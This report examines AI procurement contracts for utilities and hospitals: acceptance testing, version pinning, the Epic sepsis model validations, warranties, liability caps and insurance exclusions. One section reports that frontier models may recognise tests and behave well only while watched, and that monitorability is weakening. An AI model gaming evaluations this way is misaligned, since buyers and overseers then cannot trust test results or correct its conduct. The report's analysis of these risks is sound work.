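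| No extraction of personal data | Utility | What the model reveals | Probably, since filters can't catch everything |
| Minimum accuracy | Hospital | Product design and testing | Only if the integrator can't reach it with its own checks or another model |
| Notice of declining accuracy | Hospital | Monitoring after installation | No, the integrator can measure it |
| 30 days' notice of updates | Hospital | The timing of updates | Only if the old version disappears too soon |
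| Right to reject updates and go back | Hospital | How long old versions stay available | Yes, once the developer wants to retire the old version |
| Tests and training-data description for each version | Hospital | What the developer tests and reports at release | Yes, for the underlying model |
| Indemnity for wrong outputs | Hospital | Who pays for mistakes | No, the integrator can pay or insure itself |

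The right to reject updates is probably the demand most likely to affect developers. To honour it, an integrator needs the developer to commit to serving a fixed version of a model for a stated time, which is called version pinning. The integrator can then move each hospital to the new version when that hospital has finished its tests. After the developer retires the old version, the hospital must accept a new model or stop using the product. The Health Sector Coordinating Council tells hospitals to plan for this, and cites OpenAI's model retirements as an example of something a hospital's vendor doesn't control.

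The council also advises hospitals to negotiate at least 12 to 18 months' notice before a vendor withdraws a product. An integrator that built on Claude under Anthropic's standard terms would be promising that notice even though Anthropic could end its contract with the integrator in 30 days. The integrator might sign anyway and hope to switch models in time. If enough hospitals insisted, integrators would have good reason to ask developers for longer support. A developer that agreed would probably keep the old version running for other customers too.

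A drawback of longer support is that a hospital that stays on an old version also keeps that version's faults. The right to reject an update is useful only if the hospital can tell harmful updates from beneficial ones.

A minimum accuracy requirement might not affect the developer, because an integrator whose product fell short would probably try its own checks or another model first. Apart from the rules on data, neither template specifies how a developer should train its model.

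### What the security agencies tell operators to require

Six months before EEI's update, nine security agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which advises companies that run critical infrastructure. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart were the lead authors. The document covers language models, AI agents and other machine learning. The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology, partly because the models can produce plausible falsehoods.

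The agencies tell operators to negotiate contracts that require vendors to explain their products' AI features in detail. Vendors should supply a bill of materials listing the product's components and disclose where its AI models run. Operators should also set a policy on how vendors may use their data, ask whether the product can work on site or without a constant internet connection, and keep control over when to switch the AI features off. Most customers reach frontier models through a developer's or cloud provider's servers, so a utility that insisted on running everything on site would have far fewer models to choose from.

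One of the agencies' recommendations is that vendors tell customers if they find an indication that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. EEI's later template has no equivalent. It requires vendors to disclose security vulnerabilities within 30 days, but an assistant that sometimes puts two switching steps in the wrong order may have no security vulnerability. Under the agencies' wording, the vendor should tell the utility about this fault. The integrator would still depend on the developer to report faults that only the developer had noticed.

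CISA and its partners leave most of the testing to operators. They recommend testing first on dedicated equipment, then on realistic copies of the working system, before any trial in production. They also recommend that operators set thresholds for returning to conventional automation or manual control. These fallbacks would limit the damage from a bad update even if the developer never fixed the model.

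The agencies give an invented example of an operator setting targets for an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The targets include 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, while false alarms need only be "rare". A utility could write the percentages into a contract, but it would have to run the system for months or years to find out whether the system met them. An acceptance test would need something measurable at delivery, such as how many past failures the system detects in old data and how many false alarms it raises.

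None of this binds anybody. The agencies state that all actions under the guidance are voluntary.

### How often do vendors sign such clauses?

No published figures seem to exist on how many utilities have signed contracts with AI clauses like EEI's. The template is also too new to have influenced most of the contracts now in force. According to guidance EEI quotes on the underlying security standard, getting specific controls into a contract "may not be feasible", and not getting them doesn't count as a failure to carry out the utility's security plan. A utility can therefore comply with the standard even if its vendor refuses the wording.

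The one relevant figure for hospitals comes from a market-research press release. Newswire's *AI Governance Helps Hospitals Turn Stalled Pilots Into Fast-Track ROI* reports a survey in which six in ten hospital AI contracts did not require formal re-validation after a significant model update. That would mean about four in ten did, which is more than the developers' standard terms might suggest. But the figure covers hospital AI contracts in general, so it doesn't show how often vendors that build on frontier models accept this duty. It also doesn't show whether the vendor or the hospital must do the re-validation, or whether the hospital can refuse an update that fails. The figure is weak evidence that some buyers get terms about updates, and it doesn't cover accuracy guarantees or indemnities for wrong outputs.

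Law firms' publications can't fill the gap, because they mostly advise or predict. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* predicts that healthcare providers will demand indemnities for penalties and lawsuits over biased outputs, but doesn't show that they have them. Thompson Coburn's *Let's Talk About Warranties in AI Transactions for Health Care Organizations* notes that a warranty's final wording can favour either side, depending on bargaining power and appetite for risk. The council lists one-sided contracts and vendors who refuse to sign hospitals' privacy agreements among the sector's problems, so hospitals evidently don't always get even the basic terms.

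Hospitals may also struggle to use the rights they win. In a survey by the market-research firm Black Book, reported by HIT Consultant, only 29% of hospitals had AI policies in force that cover model inventories and sign-offs. More than a third kept incomplete records of data inputs and model versions. A hospital that doesn't know which version it is running may not notice an update in time to reject it under its contract.

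## Can an acceptance test show how a model will behave?

An acceptance test is good at detecting a model that often makes mistakes. It takes far more testing to show that serious mistakes are rare enough for a control room. The result also holds only while the model and the work stay much the same.

### How the test would run

Utilities already test control equipment at the factory and again on site before they accept it. The invented utility could test its switching-order assistant in a similar way.

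The utility would first agree the cases and pass criteria with the integrator, before either side has seen any results. The cases might be 3,000 switching jobs drawn at random from the past five years. The criteria would define a serious error, such as an order that could energise a line while a crew is working on it, and set how many serious errors the assistant may make. The contract should also name a referee, because two experienced engineers can disagree about whether an unusual switching sequence is wrong. The Health Sector Coordinating Council advises hospitals to settle their success criteria even earlier, before they evaluate vendors.

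The utility should keep the cases secret until the test. Otherwise the integrator could tune the product to them, perhaps without meaning to cheat. The two sides only need to agree on how to pick and score the cases.

A silent trial on live work comes next. The assistant drafts an order for each new job, while engineers write their own without using the draft and compare the two afterwards. If the results are good, the utility moves to supervised use, in which engineers work from the drafts, check every one and log each correction. After a few months within the agreed limits, the utility accepts the product in writing and the payment falls due.

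The contract determines what the utility gets if it rejects the product. Typically the integrator has a fixed period to repair the product and submit it again. After a second or third failure, the utility can end the contract and recover what it has paid, though probably not the cost of its engineers' time. Some contracts treat a buyer's silence as acceptance after a set number of days, so a buyer that said nothing during a months-long trial would accept the product before the trial ended. Rhode Island Energy's draft avoids this by requiring written acceptance.

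### A silent trial in Massachusetts

Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Massachusetts, ran a trial of this kind before deciding whether to use the second version of Epic's sepsis model. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the model estimates each patient's risk of it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model scored every adult patient every 15 minutes between March and August 2024. The system stored the scores without showing them to clinicians. The results cover 198,494 hospital visits.

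The researchers measured accuracy mainly by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. The AUC is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for guessing.

The AUC depended on what counted as sepsis. It was 0.94 under the definition used in US hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under the one most common in clinical research, and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance. If a contract had required an AUC of at least 0.88, the model would have passed under the first two definitions and failed under the third.

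The choice of patients mattered even more. About two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, few of whom had sepsis. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUC under the research definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75. A vendor could therefore meet a respectable-looking accuracy target mostly by scoring the easy patients correctly. The contract has to specify the definition of sepsis and which patients to include, as well as the accuracy target.

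An acceptance test also has to account for false alarms. At one threshold that balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases, but staff would have had to assess almost nine patients for each real case. Only some hospitals would accept that workload.

### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose the switching-order assistant has the same probability p of making a serious error on every order, and that one error doesn't make another more or less likely. The chance of seeing no errors in n tests is then (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The highest error rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

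$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln(0.05)}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical rule of three, after 3,000 tests without a serious error, the utility can be 95% confident that the assistant makes one in fewer than one order in 1,000. The assistant drafts 50,000 orders a year, so that rate still allows up to 50 serious errors a year.

To show that it should expect fewer than one error a year, the utility would have to show that the error rate is below 1 in 50,000. That would take about 150,000 tests without an error, equal to three years of its switching work. If an engineer took ten minutes to check each draft and cost $80 an hour, the checking alone would cost $2 million, as much as the product costs for a year. Checking the 3,000-case test would cost $40,000.

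The 50 errors are an upper limit, and the assistant may make far fewer. A flawless assistant would produce the same clean result, so the utility can't tell a flawless assistant from one that makes 50 errors without more evidence. If one error occurs during the test, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7, and the utility would need roughly 237,000 tests to get the same assurance.

A good product could also fail a very large test. An assistant that makes one serious error in 500,000 orders would make one every ten years at this utility, but it would have about a one-in-four chance of making at least one during 150,000 tests. An integrator would therefore be right to resist a contract that allowed no serious errors in the test.

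Smaller tests can still rule out poor products. An assistant that gets one job in 100 wrong has almost no chance of completing 3,000 jobs without an error. It has a 37% chance of completing 100 without one, so a monthly check on 100 old jobs would reliably reveal only a fairly large decline.

The calculation assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the live work, that whoever scores them notices every serious error, and that the assistant doesn't change. It also assumes that the cases are independent. Three thousand variations on 100 jobs give much less evidence than 3,000 separate jobs, because an assistant that misunderstands one substation's layout may get every variation of that job wrong.

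### What human checking changes

Engineers will check the drafts before anyone opens a breaker, so the utility cares most about the errors the engineers miss. The table shows what a clean test would establish if the engineers caught 95% of serious errors.

| Clean tests | Highest error rate, at 95% confidence | Most serious errors in 50,000 drafts | Most that would get past the engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
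| 100 | 3% | 1,500 | 75 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 | 2.5 |
| 7,500 | 0.04% | 20 | 1 |
| 150,000 | 0.002% | 1 | 0.05 |

With good reviewers, 7,500 clean tests, a manageable number, would give roughly the same assurance as 150,000. But the utility would need to know that its reviewers are good, which it could check by planting errors in some of the drafts. By the same rule of three, if the engineers caught all 60 planted errors, the utility could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than one in 20.

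That figure would probably overstate how many errors the engineers catch in normal work. Engineers who know about the exercise will look harder, and a planted mistake may be easier to spot than a plausible one from the model. Their attention may also fade after months of correct drafts, so they could become worse reviewers as the assistant improves. The utility would need to keep planting errors for as long as it relies on their reviews. An automatic check, such as the one that blocks orders to energise a line with a crew on it, doesn't become less reliable with repetition, but it catches only the errors that somebody wrote a rule for.

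### Epic's sepsis model

The first version of Epic's sepsis model is the best-documented case of an AI product performing worse in hospitals than its vendor reported. The model, released in 2018, was far simpler than a frontier model. It used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to combine data from a patient's record into a single risk score. Epic developed it on about 405,000 patient encounters, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it.

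Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested Epic's sepsis model on their own hospital's records. Their study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's scores predicted the onset of sepsis with an AUC of 0.63. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83, according to Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now*. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

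Much of the gap came from the definition of success. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic defined sepsis from billing codes, which don't reliably show when the illness began, though its analysis wasn't wrong. The researcher also told reporters that the model was essentially trying to predict what physicians were already doing. Epic replied to Tech Brew (2021) that the researchers' scenario left out the validation and tuning that organisations need to do before using the model. In other words, Epic expected each hospital to run something like an acceptance test.

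Later work supported the criticism about timing. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study of 77,000 adult inpatients in which the first version had an AUC of 0.87 when researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when they used only data from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. Late warnings raise measured accuracy much more than they help patients. Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across several outside studies.

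Epic replaced its sepsis model in 2022. It recommended training the new version on each hospital's own data before clinical use, according to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. Epic also adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins.

The second version of Epic's sepsis model is clearly better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on the same patients, across 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. The new version had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the vendor's figures were reasonably accurate.

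The four systems still got quite different results. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could alert at 37. Between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged at those thresholds went on to develop sepsis. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or give its nurses too many alerts.

The accuracy figures also leave out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time, which removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. The exclusion is reasonable for judging the model's predictions, but a hospital buying an early-warning system would want an acceptance test to count those patients too.

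Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it had begun work on the new model in February 2021, four months before the 2021 study appeared (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022). The study's criticism may still have influenced the result, since the new version dealt with some of the main complaints. Epic changed the product even for hospitals that had tested nothing, and a contract would need to have that kind of wider effect. But the visible pressure on Epic came from research and the press, so the case is weak evidence of what a buyer would achieve by rejecting a product under a contract.

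### How many hospitals test on their own patients?

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a US government brief by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), reports encouraging rates of evaluation among hospitals that used predictive AI built into their health records in 2024. Of these hospitals, 82% had evaluated at least some models for accuracy, and 71% had evaluated all or most of them, up from 63% a year earlier. Some 57% had evaluated all or most of their models for bias, and 58% monitored all or most of them after installation.

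Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, used the same survey but included hospitals whose models weren't built into their electronic health records. They looked at three practices: local checks for accuracy, local checks for bias, and monitoring after installation. Forty-seven percent of hospitals did all three for most or all of their models, while 33% did none of them to that extent. The figures are self-reported, and a check could have been anything from a careful silent trial to a few hours' work in a spreadsheet.

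Those questions were about predictive AI, which is easier to test. A hospital can run a database query to compare thousands of sepsis scores with what happened to the patients. But somebody usually has to check an AI-drafted note against the recording or the patient's record to find out whether it left out an allergy. Hospitals nevertheless adopted generative AI quickly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% used it in 2025, more than double the share reported a year earlier.

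The early adopters of generative AI weren't always the most careful evaluators. In Everson and colleagues' data, 61% of the hospitals that did only one of three checks on their predictive models were already using generative AI in 2024, compared with 40% of those that did all three and 28% of those that did none. Since hospitals that did no checks had the lowest rate, carelessness alone doesn't explain early adoption.

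Small hospitals also see too few cases for a precise test. Mass General Brigham's two smallest hospitals had 11,215 visits during its silent trial, but only 31 met the public health definition of sepsis. The AUC for those hospitals could have been anywhere from 0.82 to 0.94. Small hospitals could pool their results, but the differences between Michigan and Emory suggest doing so only with hospitals that have similar patients.

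### When the model changes after acceptance

A test result applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Mass General Brigham kept the model's version and settings unchanged during its silent trial. A buyer of a product built on a frontier model would need version pinning to do the same.

The clause should cover the model and also the instructions the integrator gives it, the documents it may read and the filters on its output, because the integrator can change any of these and a change could introduce a new error. The utility in the example should ask the integrator to freeze the whole configuration and give notice of every change.

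Pinning can keep customers on an outdated model. In August 2025, almost three years after Epic released a better sepsis model, more than 100 organisations were still using the original. A frozen model can also become less accurate as conditions change. Mayo Clinic Platform describes an analysis by STAT, a health news site, which found that the original sepsis model's predictive value had dropped significantly over time, even though its weights were fixed. A switching-order assistant could likewise become less accurate after a utility rebuilds its substations.

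Buyers will therefore have to accept updates eventually, and retest when they do. Retesting can be much cheaper than the original test. The utility runs the old and new versions on the same 3,000 jobs and uses software to pick out the orders whose steps differ. If there are 100, engineers read only those. An order that was right before and is now wrong is a good reason to delay the update. The utility should replace some of the jobs each time, so that the integrator doesn't gradually tune the product to a familiar test.

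If none of the 3,000 jobs got worse on retesting, the new version could still, by the rule of three, introduce a serious error in up to one order in 1,000. Collecting 150,000 results from live work would take three years, and Anthropic can end the contract on 30 days' notice under its standard terms. Few buyers will be able to show that serious errors are extremely rare in a version before they have to replace it.

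### When the model recognises the test

A frontier model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, and may give the answers it expects the evaluators to want. OpenAI says its newer models can often recognise tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

Other ways of checking on models are getting less reliable too. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before their release, reported in December 2026 that several properties that let people oversee these systems are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*). The accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

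A model's ability to recognise a test matters more to a buyer for some kinds of failure than for others. It won't much help a model that can't read a substation diagram. The greater danger is with conduct, such as whether an AI agent stays within its permissions, asks before doing something irreversible or admits that a task failed. A model could do all of these during an acceptance test and stop afterwards. More tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model could recognise those too.

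Silent trials are the best available test for products that only draft or summarise. The model receives the same live jobs as in normal use, so little in them reveals that it is being tested. Silent trials are harder to run for agents that take actions, because somebody has to simulate the breakers, records or messages that respond to the agent. AIAIAI.FYI warns that inconsistencies in such simulations can reveal the test. A utility's simulator would need to reproduce the missing labels and out-of-date drawings of a real network, which engineers building a tidy test might well leave out.

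### Starting small and being able to stop

No test before acceptance can show for certain how a model will behave, so a buyer also needs ways to limit the damage afterwards. One way is to release a new version in stages. The utility could use it in a single district for its first 1,000 orders, with two engineers checking each draft. If the assistant made a serious error in one order in 1,000, the utility could expect one such error at that stage, instead of 50 across a year's work. It would still have a 37% chance of seeing none, so a first stage without serious errors would be reassuring but far from conclusive.

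The utility can also monitor the assistant in use and keep a contractual right to stop using it. Engineers check every draft anyway, so if they log their corrections, the utility gets the results of 50,000 realistic tests a year for little extra money. The contract could let the utility suspend the product, and the fees, whenever engineers find two serious errors within a month. If the assistant averaged one such error a year, this would happen by chance in about one month in 300, so a suspension would nearly always mean that something had gone wrong.

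Monitoring measures performance on the real work, so it covers unfamiliar jobs, new versions and models that behave better in tests than in use. But it can't count errors that the engineers miss, and it detects problems only after they occur. The right to stop is little use if nobody at the utility can still write a switching order by hand. For agents that work too fast for people to check each step, buyers would have to rely more on automated monitors. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many such techniques are new and that researchers poorly understand their limits.

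For a product that only drafts, monitoring with a right to stop is probably the most useful of these protections, and the utility can get it from the integrator alone. Version pinning is harder because it needs the developer's agreement. A log of failures could lead the developer to correct the model, but only if the integrator passed it on and the developer found the same fault among enough other customers to make it worth correcting.

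## Can warranties and indemnities make vendors pay for failures?

Warranties and indemnities can make a vendor pay for a failure, but under ordinary terms the payment will seldom cover more than a small part of a serious loss. They give a frontier developer a reason to improve its model only if the developer could lose more than the improvement costs, which is usually not the case when liability is capped at twelve months' fees.

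### What the buyer has to prove

Suppose the invented utility's assistant drafts a switching order with two steps reversed, and the engineer who checks it misses the mistake. Carrying out the order injures a contractor and burns out a transformer. To recover from the integrator, the utility must show that the integrator made a promise, that the product didn't meet it, and that this breach caused the loss. It must also show that the contract doesn't exclude that kind of loss, and it can recover only up to the contract's liability cap.

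A warranty can be express or implied. Under Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the sales law of nearly every US state, a seller's factual statements about its goods become express warranties if they form part of the basis of the bargain. The law also implies a warranty that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. If the seller knows the buyer's particular purpose and the buyer relies on the seller's judgement, the goods must suit that purpose too. Sellers can disclaim these implied warranties with words such as "as is". Most AI vendors also disclaim the accuracy of outputs, according to Epstein Becker Green.

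Express warranties are harder to disclaim than implied ones. *When the Tool Breaks* (Austin Litle, Morris and Das, 2026) argues that vendors of legal AI tools create express warranties when they advertise reliability, and that their terms of service can't cancel those warranties. The same argument might help a utility whose integrator advertised reliable switching orders. But large contracts usually state that the written document is the whole agreement, which can prevent the utility from relying on sales presentations in court.

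Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code may not apply, because it governs sales of goods. A utility that uses an assistant over the internet never receives a copy of it, so a court may treat the contract as one for services. Courts have often applied Article 2 to packaged software, but the law on hosted software is less settled. A service contract typically implies only that the supplier will work with reasonable skill. The utility can avoid most of this uncertainty by writing the promise it wants into the contract.

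Causation is difficult to prove when a person checks the output. The integrator would argue that the engineer's approval caused the accident. Austin Litle and colleagues argue that a lawyer's failure to verify AI output should reduce the damages in a tort claim but not free the vendor from liability. A court might be less generous to a utility that had promised in its contract to check every draft.

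The exclusion of consequential damages can also bar claims for more than lost revenue. Under Article 2, damage that a defective product does to the buyer's other property counts as consequential, so the exclusion could defeat the claim for the transformer. The contract should list the losses the utility wants covered, such as repairs and emergency power, and classify them as direct damages.

### Why an indemnity may not pay for the transformer

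An indemnity could make the integrator pay the injured contractor's claim, but it may not cover damage to the utility's own transformer, because many indemnities cover only third-party claims. Some courts also read unclear indemnities that way. In *Hooper Associates v. AGS Computers*, a 1989 dispute over a computer system, New York's highest court refused to let a customer use an indemnity to recover the legal fees of suing its supplier, because the clause didn't make it unmistakably clear that it covered lawsuits between the two companies. A utility that wants an indemnity to cover its own losses should therefore state that explicitly in the contract.

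Some liabilities can't be passed on in full, even by a clearly worded contract. PLUS's *Managing AI Deployment Risks* (2026), an article for the professional liability industry, describes federal cases in which courts refused to let a business shift all of its liability for discrimination to a supplier. In one, a property developer couldn't recover from the architect whose designs allegedly broke disability-access rules. The court reasoned that denying indemnification encourages businesses to take care. Some courts do let a business recover a supplier's proportionate share.

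The same limit could apply to a hospital facing a discrimination claim over an AI tool, although these cases weren't about hospital AI. PLUS suggests that courts will probably view clauses requiring regular testing, audits and transparency more favourably than attempts to shift all the risk.

### A vague warranty and a measurable one

The utility's lawyers might draft a warranty like this:

> The assistant will produce accurate and reliable switching orders in line with industry standards.

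Its engineers might prefer this:

> Each quarter, no more than five of the assistant's drafts will contain a serious error, as defined in Exhibit A. The utility's engineers will count errors before correcting them, and a named referee will settle disputes. If the count exceeds five, the integrator will refund half the quarter's fees and, within 30 days, correct the product or restore the previous version.

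Suppose the assistant makes one serious error in 5,000 drafts, or 2.5 in an average quarter of 12,500 drafts. The number of errors would exceed five by bad luck in only about one quarter in 24. If a new model raised the rate to one in 1,000, there would be about a 98% chance of more than five errors in the first full quarter. The decline would therefore quickly show up under the measurable warranty, which would rarely penalise a good product. Under the vague warranty, the two sides would need experts to argue about what industry standards require of an AI that drafts switching orders.

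The measurable warranty gives the utility little protection against a single disaster. One error that costs $40 million doesn't breach it, because the clause allows five serious errors a quarter. Even if there were more than five, the specified refund would be only $250,000. The vague warranty might serve the utility better here, since it is hard to call an order that injures a worker accurate, though the integrator would reply that a reliable product can still make a mistake.

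For the worst errors, the utility could also require an absolute promise that the product will never display an order to energise a line when its records show a crew working on it. An integrator can safely promise this if it has built an automatic check that blocks such orders.

Some healthcare vendors appear to have agreed to measurable warranties. ArentFox Schiff reproduces a sample warranty, taken from recent AI service agreements, that requires outputs to meet accuracy metrics set out in an exhibit. The vendor also needs the customer's approval to change the language models named in the contract. The sample leaves out the metrics, so it doesn't show how demanding they were.

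### How a cap weakens the incentive

A precaution is worth roughly the reduction in the chance of a loss, multiplied by the amount that the party would have to pay:

$$V = (p_0 - p_1) \times \min(L, C)$$

Here p₀ and p₁ are the yearly chances of the loss before and after the precaution, L is the size of the loss, and C is the cap on what the party can owe. For a party without a cap, L replaces C.

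Suppose better training would cut the yearly chance of a $40 million switching accident from 2% to 1%. The reduction is worth $400,000 a year to the utility. A developer whose liability is capped at $200,000 saves at most $2,000 a year, and less if some claims against it would fail. The table shows how many such utilities would have to use the system for a $10 million improvement to repay its cost within a year, first counting the utilities' savings and then only the developer's.

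| Who would pay for the accident | Most it could lose | Yearly value of the precaution, per customer | Customers needed to repay $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility, without compensation | $40 million | $400,000 | 25 |
| Integrator, capped at its yearly fee | $2 million | $20,000 | 500 |
| Developer, capped at its yearly fee | $200,000 | $2,000 | 5,000 |
| Developer, capped at five times its yearly fee | $1 million | $10,000 | 1,000 |

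For 100 such utilities, the improvement would prevent expected losses of $40 million in the first year, so it is worth making. But it would save the developer only $200,000 in liability. The savings on capped liability alone wouldn't cover the developer's cost until it had 5,000 such customers, and the United States has only about 3,000 electric utilities. If the benefit lasted five years, 1,000 customers would be enough, but the improvement would have to carry over to several new versions of the model.

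### Reputation, renewals and injured people

Besides liability to its customers, the risk of losing business gives a developer reason to prevent accidents. Suppose half of its $200,000 annual fee is profit and the utility would otherwise have stayed for five years. Losing that customer would cost the developer $500,000, more than twice the cap. If news of the accident drove away 100 similar customers, the developer would lose $50 million. Cutting the yearly chance of that by one percentage point would be worth $500,000 to the developer, more than the precaution is worth to the utility.

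Fear of publicity could therefore influence a developer much more than a warranty does, but only if other customers learn which model failed and have another supplier they can realistically use. A confidential settlement may prevent them from finding out.

The injured contractor also adds pressure, because someone who never signed the contract isn't bound by its liability cap. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida ruled on whether *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a chatbot, could go ahead. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026) treats the ruling as a turning point for claims that an AI system's design was defective, though the court did not decide whether the company was liable.

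If the contractor had a $10 million claim against the developer and a one-in-five chance of winning it, the precaution would be worth $20,000 a year to the developer, ten times its value under the cap. However, some developers' terms require customers to indemnify them for claims over outputs. Tort law would probably help the utility less, because courts often refuse to let businesses use it to recover purely financial losses that their contracts already deal with. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, would create federal claims against AI developers for defective design, failure to warn and breach of express warranty, according to the law firm Baker Donelson.

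### Higher caps and the integrator in the middle

ArentFox Schiff says tiered liability caps are becoming more common in healthcare, with higher limits for clinical tools than for administrative ones. National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) recommends exempting indemnities from the cap, so that the customer doesn't have to pay any damages above the cap when a third party is injured.

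A $40 million liability cap would give the developer as strong an incentive to prevent a failure as the utility has. But a 2% yearly chance of losing $40 million is an expected cost of $800,000 a year, four times the developer's fee. The developer would have to charge about $1 million a year to earn what it earned before. The utility already bears that risk, so paying the higher price could still make sense if the developer can reduce the risk more cheaply than the utility can.

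One faulty release could also produce claims from many customers at once. For a developer with 5,000 customers like this one, ordinary caps of $200,000 would add up to $1 billion, and caps of five times the fees would add up to $5 billion. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites reporting that OpenAI has insurance of up to about $300 million for emerging AI risks. If every customer had a valid claim, even the ordinary caps could exceed that coverage, so developers have a sound financial reason to resist higher caps.

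If the integrator accepts a $10 million liability cap in its contract with the utility but can recover only $200,000 from the developer, it could have to cover up to $9.8 million itself. That is almost five years of fees from the utility, and a small software firm might go bankrupt before paying it all. National Law Review argues that vendors should answer for third-party components because they chose them. This would encourage integrators to choose models carefully and add checks, but it would give the developer little reason to act unless its own contract with the integrator had a higher cap.

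### Buyers who take less care

A buyer may become careless once somebody else pays for its mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. At ten minutes a draft and $80 an hour, the utility spends about $667,000 a year checking the assistant's work. If the integrator covered every loss, the utility could save most of that by approving drafts unread. Accidents would still injure its workers and anger its regulator, but the utility would have less reason to protect the checking budget.

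The contract could make compensation depend on the utility completing its checks, though the integrator might then use one skipped review to reject an otherwise good claim. The contract could instead require the utility to pay a share of each loss, perhaps 20%, so that it still has a reason to catch errors. Hospitals have another reason to stay careful, because under current law in most states, physicians remain responsible for AI recommendations they use in patient care, regardless of the vendor's contract (*Before you sign*, Medical Economics, 2026).

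### What insurers will cover

Ordinary business policies used to cover many AI losses by default, because they didn't mention AI. Insurers are starting to withdraw that cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms behind most US general liability policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. Another applies to a company's liability for its products and completed work.

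Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that the exclusions define generative AI as any machine-learning system trained on data that can create content or responses. The switching-order assistant fits that definition. If both companies' policies contained the broadest exclusion, the utility could have no insurance against the contractor's claim, and the integrator could have none for its promise to pay that claim. The integrator's professional cover might not help either. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* reports that some insurers are declining to cover AI outputs under the errors-and-omissions policies that technology companies buy.

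It isn't clear how many policies contain these exclusions. CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of insurers' requests by April. But insurers don't have to use an exclusion once it is approved. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. A lawyer told Insurance Journal (2026) that some insurers may charge extra for AI risks instead of excluding them.

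Insurers worry most about one fault producing many claims. Lyons gives the example of a miscalibrated AI vision system that lets an entire defective production run through, leading to thousands of identical claims. Insurance normally works by pooling losses that are unlikely to happen together, and insurers have little claims history for pricing this kind of risk.

Specialist insurers sell cover for AI failures, often after testing the product. Munich Re offers policies that back a vendor's performance warranty. In February 2026 the insurer Mosaic began offering similar cover, up to 15 million euros or dollars (Mixides, 2026, *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*). It pays when a model misses an accuracy target, which Mosaic sets for each model and guarantee, according to The Royal Gazette. The integrator could probably insure the measurable warranty this way,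 but not the vague one. Munich Re says its cover suits frequent, low-severity events, so it would suit quarterly refunds better than a $40 million accident.

Armilla, another specialist, assesses a model before insuring it. Its policy might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, according to the Financial Times' *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors*. Chaucer, which underwrites Armilla's policies, told the newspaper it would refuse systems it considered too likely to fail.

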